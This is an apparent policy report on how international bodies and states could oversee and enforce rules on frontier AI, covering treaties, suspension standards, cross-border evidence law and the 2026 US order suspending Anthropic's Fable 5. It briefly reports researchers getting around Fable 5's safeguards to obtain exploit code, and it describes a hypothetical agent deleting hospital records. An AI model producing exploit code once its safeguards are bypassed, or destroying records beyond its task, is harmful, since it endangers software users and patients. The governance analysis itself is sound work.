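Most international organisations judge governments and leave it to them to control companies. Three existing systems do this in different ways.

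The IAEA's Board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board reported Iran in 2006, and years of UN sanctions, together with American and European restrictions on oil and banking, helped bring about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme. This took nine years, and the agreement did not last. The United States left it in 2018, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025. Reporting failed more clearly with North Korea, which refused a special inspection in 1993. The Security Council urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

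The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government supervises its airlines and publishes serious concerns. It can't ground an aircraft, but other governments can act on what it finds. In 2015, ICAO published a serious concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017. Similar pressure has failed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The EU began banning its airlines in 2006, and the ban was still in force in 2025. The Congolese government may lack the money and trained staff to meet the standards, and a ban doesn't provide them.

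The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then check transactions with those countries more carefully or avoid them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The United Arab Emirates joined the list of countries under increased monitoring in 2022, stepped up its investigations and prosecutions, and came off it in 2024. North Korea has been on the more serious list since 2011 with no visible improvement, and the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

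Pressure succeeded where a country depended on access to other countries' markets and was able to make the changes. An AI agency might therefore be able to influence a country that rents out data centres and wants foreign customers. Pressure would probably work less well on the United States and China, which have a great deal to lose from trade restrictions but can also retaliate. None of these systems has forced a great power to change a policy it considered essential to its security.

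### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system based partly on aviation and FATF. It would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and create an International AI Organization.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet the standards. It certifies countries, while national regulators deal with the companies.
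3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling them AI chips.
4. A country may have to enforce these bans in order to keep its own certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would normally prefer others to bear the cost of cutting off trade. Under this proposal, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to the certified market. States would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them as with ordinary sanctions.

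Trager and colleagues also think countries with leading developers would find certification easier to accept, because companies would reveal their secrets only to their own government's regulator. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise wants an international agency to monitor national regulators, supported by an agreement on chips.

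The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to write the software in a car's brakes. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. But customs laboratories can identify ozone-depleting chemicals. Bans on chips and hosted services would be more practical, because there are fewer sellers and they keep records of their customers.

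Another weakness of certification is that it applies to a whole country. If one company breaks the rules and its regulator does nothing, the organisation can only threaten the country's certification, which would also penalise companies that comply. It would probably hesitate to do this to the United States or China, because the rest of the world depends on their models and chips. The threat would be more credible if a partial certificate could exclude a single company or data centre.

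### Powers in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, combines the two designs. It would give an international technical body direct control over training. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. Its director-general could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it.

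Under the draft, a government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council calls a challenge inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours, much sooner than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

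The draft also lowers the standard of proof by treating any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. That is reasonable for deciding whether to halt a training run, but much more dangerous as grounds for force, which the draft also permits. A state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The draft describes these steps as a last resort, generally to be taken after sanctions, but the council would review an attack only after it had begun. An error by one country's intelligence service could therefore start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such action, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and that written rules might limit it.

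*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, Just Security, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. Verifiability also matters for penalties, because a regulator can show that a company exceeded a compute limit or skipped a test much more easily than it can show that the company was careless.

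### The voluntary alternative

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on companies' consent. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know all the standards.

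The accord's great advantage is speed. Its first deadlines come three months after signature, whereas the Commission gained powers over these models two years after the EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Voluntary commitments may also let auditors test methods that a treaty could later require. But a company that breaks its promise faces no set penalty, and the accord does not bind developers that never signed. The government can still press companies in other ways, as it did in June, though this pressure would probably be less predictable for them than a law that specified the grounds for intervention and a right of appeal.

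### Suspension before proof

The hardest question is whether an agency should be able to suspend a system before proving anything. The law could let the agency act on suspicion and defend its decision afterwards, or require it to first convince a court that danger is imminent.

The choice partly depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, H the harm that a suspension would then prevent, and C the cost of the suspension to the company and its users. A suspension is worthwhile if:

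p × H > C

Suppose suspending an AI system for ten days costs €500 million. If the suspension could prevent €10 billion of damage, it is worthwhile when the suspicion has more than a 5 per cent chance of being correct. If it could prevent only €1 billion, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A court that always required the danger to be more likely than not would therefore apply roughly the right standard to the smaller threat, but far too strict a standard to the larger one.

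The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the risk of waiting to intervene. After the first crash, in October 2018, American regulators let the other aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet only after a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. "Imminent danger" may be even harder to prove for AI, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A strict standard would also reward developers for withholding that evidence.

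Acting early can also do harm. In March 2021, several European countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over rare blood clots. The EU's medicines regulator confirmed within days that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of these countries resumed vaccination, but public trust in the vaccine had fallen. Hospitals and businesses that rely on an AI model would suffer if it were suspended overnight. Officials may also overestimate H, since the public would blame them for a disaster but might not notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary suspension. In an international agency, a government might raise the alarm mainly to hurt a rival country's companies.

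The protection a court can provide depends heavily on how quickly it rules. If the harm would be spread evenly over ten days, waiting one day for a ruling would lose only a tenth of the protection. But if an AI agent is already attacking outsiders, as in AISI's July accident, even a day may be too long.

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order interim measures on a prima facie finding of a breach, but only a judge can order that users' access to a whole service be blocked. The judge can do this only if other measures have failed and the breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The block normally lasts four weeks and can be renewed.

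An AI agency could have the power to suspend a system for up to 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, after which it would need a judge's approval to continue. The judge would require stronger evidence for each extension, but would accept weaker evidence where the possible harm was very large. If the developer refused to hand over its logs or allow a test, the judge could extend the suspension for that reason alone, much as the IAEA's Board can act when inspectors cannot verify a state's declarations. The agency should also choose the narrowest measure that would work, such as cutting an agent's internet access while leaving the chatbot running. It should compensate the developer if the suspicion turned out to be unreasonable.

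## Obtaining evidence held in another country

A judge who has to decide within 72 hours whether an AI system should stay suspended needs evidence quickly, and much of it may be abroad. Suppose a developer has its offices in country A, keeps its model's weights on rented servers in country B and stores its logs in country C. One of its AI agents deletes patient records at several hospitals in country D, and some patients get the wrong treatment. D's investigators can examine the hospitals' computers and interview the staff. To find out why the agent deleted the records, they would also need the logs, the model and the developer's engineers, which are all outside D.

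### The Lotus judgment

The basic rule comes from a 1927 ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1926, the French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish ship in international waters, and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that only French courts could try him, but the Permanent Court ruled for Turkey.

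The judges distinguished between applying a law and enforcing it. A state is largely free to apply its law, in its own courts, to something that happened abroad. In this case, the collision had also affected a Turkish ship. But a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. For example, the judges said a warship would break international law if it sent an officer aboard a foreign ship to take evidence after a collision.

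Many lawyers now think the first rule is too broad and would require a real link between the state and the conduct, such as harm within its territory. The second rule still stands. D could therefore fine the developer under its own law for harm that happened in D, but it could not send inspectors to the data centre in B without B's consent.

B can give that consent for a single visit, or in advance by treaty, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have done. A treaty binds B's government, but B usually also needs a national law to require private owners to admit inspectors. The United States passed such a law for chemical inspections in 1998. Under that law, the government can ask a judge for a warrant if a factory owner refuses entry. The law also lets the president turn inspectors away on national security grounds, an exception the convention does not contain. An international agency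 has no territory, so it would need consent everywhere, including in D.

### Logging in from abroad

States disagree about whether D's investigators may connect to the servers in B from their own desks. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to download data from servers in Russia. An American judge accepted the evidence, while Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

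People who think such access is lawful argue that the investigators never leave their own country and often cannot tell where the data are because cloud companies move files around. Opponents reply that the commands run on a machine in another state, with the same result as if an officer had gone there and copied the disk. The warship example supports the opponents, since the judges objected to taking evidence without permission, but it involved an officer physically boarding a ship.

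The states that negotiated the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001 could not agree on when investigators may reach data in another country without asking its government. Article 32 allows this between member countries if the data is public or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents. The treaty neither authorises nor forbids such access in other situations. It now has 82 parties, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026), but China and Russia are not among them.

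The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note # 3 Transborder access to data (Article 32)* (2014) sets out the parties' agreed reading, which makes the second situation quite narrow. It covers only specific criminal cases in which investigators know which country the data are in. Investigators may not force or deceive the person who consents. A cloud company can rarely consent for its customers, because it holds but does not own their data.

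In the example, the developer owns the weights, so it could probably let D's police download them from B if B and D were both parties. The company that rents out the servers could not give that permission. It is less clear whether the developer could consent to sharing the logs, because they contain other people's conversations and perhaps hospital records. The developer's consent may also not be voluntary if it expects a suspension for refusing.

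### What criminal investigators can use

The Budapest Convention's Second Protocol would let investigators ask a foreign service provider directly for a customer's identity. It would also speed up requests between governments, especially in emergencies. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* page lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications, and the protocol needs five to take effect.

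The United States took a different approach after a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in a data centre in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not apply to emails stored abroad. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court, which dismissed it as moot in April 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*.

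The U.S. *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires communications and cloud providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over customer data they control, wherever it is stored. If the developer in the example rented its servers in B from an American cloud company, American prosecutors with a warrant could demand the weights without asking B. Microsoft told the French Senate in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain data this way, according to the Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026).

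This helps American investigators, but D gets much less from the Act. A foreign government can send orders directly to American providers only if it has an agreement with the United States. Each order must concern a serious crime and name a specific person, account or device. It may not target a "US person", a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States. If A were the United States, D could use an agreement to get data from the account of a foreign hacker who had misused the agent, but not the developer's own files. D also could not send an order on behalf of a third government. This rule does not mention international organisations, but the Act lets the United States exclude any order it considers improper.

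Only the United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. Talks with Canada and the EU have stalled, according to Lawfare. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) attributes the freeze in EU talks to events earlier that year.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. Under it, a judge in one member state can order a provider established or represented in another to produce data, and Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes that the storage location is not decisive. If D were in the EU and the developer had enough users there, D's judge could order the logs from C through the developer's EU representative.

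Under the procedure described in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026), a provider normally has 10 days to answer an order for data, or 8 hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. An order can also require the provider to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Refusal can cost the provider up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Orders for messages or traffic data are generally limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions mainly for computer crimes. If compliance would break the law of a country outside the EU, a court weighs the interests of both sides.

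Only the 8-hour deadline fits comfortably within a 72-hour suspension. The system is also incomplete. EU member states had to pass laws on representatives by February 2026, but Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and many other countries still had significant gaps on the day the regulation began to apply.

The UN cybercrime convention would cover more countries, but it is further from taking effect. According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), it has 96 signatures and three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The United States has not signed.

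The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, as published by the Council of the European Union (2025), relies mainly on mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. States would have to help each other obtain electronic evidence of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They could refuse if the conduct is not a crime in their own country, or if helping would harm their sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The requesting state could not use the evidence for a different investigation without the sender's consent, so its prosecutors could not freely pass logs to an AI agency.

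Traditional mutual assistance is slow, too. When the European Commission proposed the e-Evidence rules, it said the average request took ten months. That is longer than the six months for which the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep their logs.

### The gap for safety regulators

All these instruments are designed for criminal cases. The UN convention's hacking and data-deletion offences, for example, require intent. If nobody meant the agent to delete the hospital records, D may be investigating a serious accident with no suspect.

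| Evidence | Whose consent D needs | If D suspects a serious crime | If it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital computers and staff, in D | No foreign state's | D's own law | D's own law |
| Logs, in C | C's for a search there; the developer's for a voluntary download | Article 32, mutual assistance from C, or an e-Evidence order if D is in the EU | Voluntary disclosure |
| Weights, in B | B's for a visit or seizure; the developer's for a voluntary download | Article 32 or mutual assistance from B | Voluntary access |
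| Engineers and documents, in A | A's for compulsory interviews or searches | Mutual assistance from A | Voluntary interviews, if A permits them |

A new AI treaty could replace every entry in the last column except the first with a legal duty. Governments are not working on such duties in the UN cybercrime talks, where they will meet in January 2027 to consider a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Chinese and Russian proposals to add AI offences. China's proposal would cover intentionally spreading false information with AI. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want proof of a gap before they accept new offences. Even if adopted, the new offences would not help a regulator investigate an accident.

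Financial regulators offer a better model. More than 120 of them have signed a memorandum, first agreed in 2002, under which they collect bank records, trading records and statements for each other's investigations, criminal or not. The memorandum is not legally binding, but a regulator can join only after showing that its national law allows it to collect and share this information. Under a similar memorandum for AI, D's regulator could ask C's to obtain the logs, and neither would have to act abroad.

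### Laws that forbid disclosure

Even a cooperative developer may not be free to hand over evidence. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In serious cases, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), and the company can lose its business licence. If C were China, the developer could not lawfully let D's police download the logs without that approval. It is unclear whether an international agency would count as a foreign law enforcement body. China could settle this by giving standing approval when it joined the treaty.

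Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation is narrower because it covers only personal data, which the logs almost certainly contain. A foreign order to disclose such data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual assistance treaty. The regulation also allows transfers on other grounds, including important reasons of public interest. An AI treaty that the EU had joined could serve as that agreement, but the agency would still have to protect the data properly.

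American law has a similar effect. It generally bars providers from giving the contents of customers' messages to foreign governments, and CLOUD Act agreements lift that bar. Without an agreement, a company may have to break one country's law to comply with another's. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges that such conflicts can continue where no agreement applies.

Trade secrecy is usually a weaker obstacle, because governments can require companies to disclose secrets to regulators. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets leaves such duties intact. American law protects employees who confidentially report suspected violations to federal, state or local officials, but it does not mention international officials. An American engineer who told the agency about a hidden test result might therefore face a lawsuit. A treaty should require its members to extend this protection to people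 who talk to the agency.

Some trade agreements also restrict demands for source code. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, bars governments from requiring access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. It exempts software used in critical infrastructure but has no specific exception for regulators' investigations, although its general exceptions might cover some.

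The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms expressed in source code, but regulators and courts can demand the code or the algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if they guard against leaks. This exception would probably cover an inquiry into the deleted hospital records, but it might not cover weekly monitoring. The exception is for authorities of member states, so an international agency would have to work through one of them.

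These clauses are less of an obstacle than they may appear. They do not mention model weights, which are arguably not source code, and a regulator could usually demand a test of the model instead of access to its code.

### Getting evidence without going abroad

D can avoid much of this by making the developer bring the evidence to D, for example by requiring it to appoint a local representative. The EU's AI Act requires this of most foreign providers of general-purpose models before they start selling in the EU. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request.

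A representative is useful only if it can obtain the evidence, and a law firm that merely receives mail for a provider cannot retrieve logs from C. The e-Evidence rules address this by requiring providers to give representatives the necessary powers and resources, and by making both provider and representative liable for penalties. However, Salgado and colleagues note that the member state where a provider places its representative becomes responsible for enforcing orders against it. Providers therefore have a reason to choose a country with a relaxed or overworked authority. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting any affected state, or the agency itself, start enforcement.

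D can also make disclosure a condition of market access. The United States did this with Chinese companies' auditors. For more than a decade, China kept American accounting inspectors away from the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to ban trading in a company's shares if the inspectors could not examine its auditor. China signed an access agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They reviewed eight audits and found that in seven, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their conclusions.

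This is an encouraging precedent for AI, because China gave access to sensitive records that it had long withheld on grounds of sovereignty. But the United States could offer access to the world's largest stock market. A developer might leave a small country like Barbados rather than meet its conditions, so small countries would do better to set conditions together.

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would write the condition into a contract. Companies that offer programming interfaces to advanced models would agree to follow an international organisation's standards, and could lose access keys if they broke them. Member states would handle enforcement. The scheme is modelled on ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names largely through private contracts.

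Contracts could speed up cooperation because the developer would already have agreed to hand over its logs. But the developer's consent would not allow it to export logs that C's law required to stay in the country. ICANN also controls something that website owners need, whereas AI companies can create their own interfaces. Bayer recognises this and calls the proposed bottleneck artificial. It would therefore work only if governments required companies to use it.

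### Joint tests and shared inspections

National AI institutes can also test a model together, each working in its own country and using access the developer provides. No institute exercises official power abroad, so this does not conflict with the Lotus rule. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 this way before its full release in December 2024. The American institute found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent.

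A larger group of institutes later tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and human reviewers found that automatic graders were sometimes unreliable. D would benefit from taking part in such tests if the safeguards were weak in its language, because testers in A might never have tried it. But these exercises relied on public weights or a willing developer, so they do not show that institutes could test a model whose owner objected.

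Rivals would find joint testing harder. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks could expose national security secrets, and that a partner could plant a back door in shared software. They consider research on verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured the other's nuclear tests to compare monitoring methods. American and Chinese institutes could likewise try out a sealed test environment on a harmless model before either trusted it with a secret one.

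If A's institute has already inspected the developer, D could also accept its findings. The EU and the United States do this for medicines factories. To avoid duplicate visits, each relies on the inspections the other carries out in the other's territory, but can still inspect for itself. American regulators first assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state, finishing in 2019.

Critics object that recognition rewards lenient inspectors, because a company that passes the easiest inspection can sell in every market. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone across the EU. TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier PIP hired to check its quality controls, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and missed the fraud, which French health inspectors uncovered in 2010. A government institute does not depend on the developer's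 fees, but A may still want to protect a company that brings it jobs and tax revenue, while patients in D bear the risk.

The agency could reduce this problem by repeating some inspections at random. If A's institute wrongly passed 20 models and the agency repeated one inspection in ten, it would have an 88 per cent chance of re-examining at least one of them. With only three such models, the chance would fall to 27 per cent. Since few countries have more than a handful of leading developers, the agency would need to repeat a much larger share, or send an observer to every important inspection.

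## Enforcing an order on online services and copied models

Suppose country D now has enough evidence to suspend the AI agent that deleted its hospitals' records. D can order the hospitals to stop using the agent because they are on its territory, and that would protect its own patients. To stop the agent everywhere, D needs help from a company that controls part of the service. Most of these companies are abroad, where D cannot act without consent.

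### Where an order can take hold

| Who receives the order | What it can stop | How quickly | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A hosted model, worldwide or in chosen countries | Hours | Rival models, and any copies of the weights outside the developer's control |
| Cloud host | Everything on the chips it rents to that customer | Hours to days | The same model on another company's chips |
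| App store | New downloads and updates of an app | About a day | Installed apps and the website |
| Payment firm | Sales to paying customers | Days | Free use, and payment by other means |
| Network operator | Most connections from one country | Hours to days | Use from abroad, or through connections that appear to come from abroad |
| Site that distributes weights | New downloads from that site | Hours | Copies that people already have, and other sites |
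| Issuer of chip licences (not yet in use) | All work on the chips it stops licensing | When the current licence runs out | Chips that need no licence |

If the model is hosted, the developer is the best target for an order because it can withdraw the model from every customer at once. Each of the other companies controls only one route to the model, and a determined operator can often find another. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler returned with a different host about five weeks later. A leading AI developer would find it harder to switch hosts because it needs many thousands of chips, but someone running a single copy of a model could do it in an afternoon.

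Payment firms have strong leverage over services that depend on subscriptions. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the video site Pornhub after reports of illegal videos. Within four days, the site took down most of its videos.

Network blocks can work even when some users get around them. In August 2024, a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered network operators to block X, which had refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Some people kept using X through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country, even though the judge threatened them with daily fines. X also got around the block for a day by changing how it routed its traffic. After 39 days, X had paid about $5 million in fines, suspended the accounts and appointed a representative, and the judge lifted the block. Although some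 users had kept their access, X had lost most of a large market.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The fastest and widest shutdown of an AI service so far began with a letter to one company, Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

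The US government learned of their report and acted on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an individual licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He said military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give details.

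The letter arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison still had access that evening and ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the replies stopped at 9.59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

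The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could exclude every foreigner only by excluding everyone. An agency could avoid this by basing its orders on things a provider can check, such as the country of a billing address or a list of verified organisations. The Commerce Department did this two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

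### Is the use of a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on its power to control exports. It can privately tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence, and it has often done so to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

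Lutnick cited two grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict people from every country, including allies.

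Both grounds also require an export. Sending the weights abroad would probably count as one. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to them. Someone who uses a hosted model sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights, the code or the model's structure.

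Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Its rules on deemed exports also leave out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. Mayer Brown adds that in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had that power.

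The best argument on the other side concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could acquire much of a model's ability this way without seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing so. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that some individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. Both arguments would justify limits on bulk use or on certain answers, but they are much weaker grounds for blocking ordinary uses, such as a Canadian lawyer summarising a contract.

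Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Legion said the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Access came back before any ruling, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

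Later, on 15 November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule brings cloud hosts further under export control, but it covers renting chips, not using a hosted model. A treaty should avoid the dispute by stating that the agency's powers cover access to a model as well as possession of its weights.

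### How the order ended

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. A group of American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its partners in the US and abroad.

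Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The department set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

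Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing capacity for joint research. The government got this in 18 days, and an agency would find it valuable, although some of it continued existing cooperation.

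It is less clear that the shutdown made anyone safer. Anthropic gave the task from the Amazon report to eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. The order could not have applied to one of these models, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, and the government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it.

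The order influenced companies it was not addressed to. Kessler said developers now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the government's voluntary testing process. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

The United States could do all this because Anthropic is an American company. Its managers faced prosecution at home if they refused, and they controlled all access to the models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. No other government could have shut the models down worldwide so quickly.

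### What Italy and Clearview's regulators achieved

Three years earlier, in March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT and no check on users' ages. A software fault had also exposed some users' payment details. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

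The authority then published a list of conditions, and the service returned on 28 April after OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training, and an age confirmation step for Italian users. Users in other countries kept their access throughout. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome later annulled the fine.

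Users adapted quickly to the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor rose.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores by then, and the authority ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data. But Italian users could still reach the website, and anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them elsewhere. Italy's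 consumer protection regulator later got DeepSeek to promise clearer warnings about false answers. This was a much smaller demand than the privacy order, which would have required DeepSeek to change how it handled data or leave Italy.

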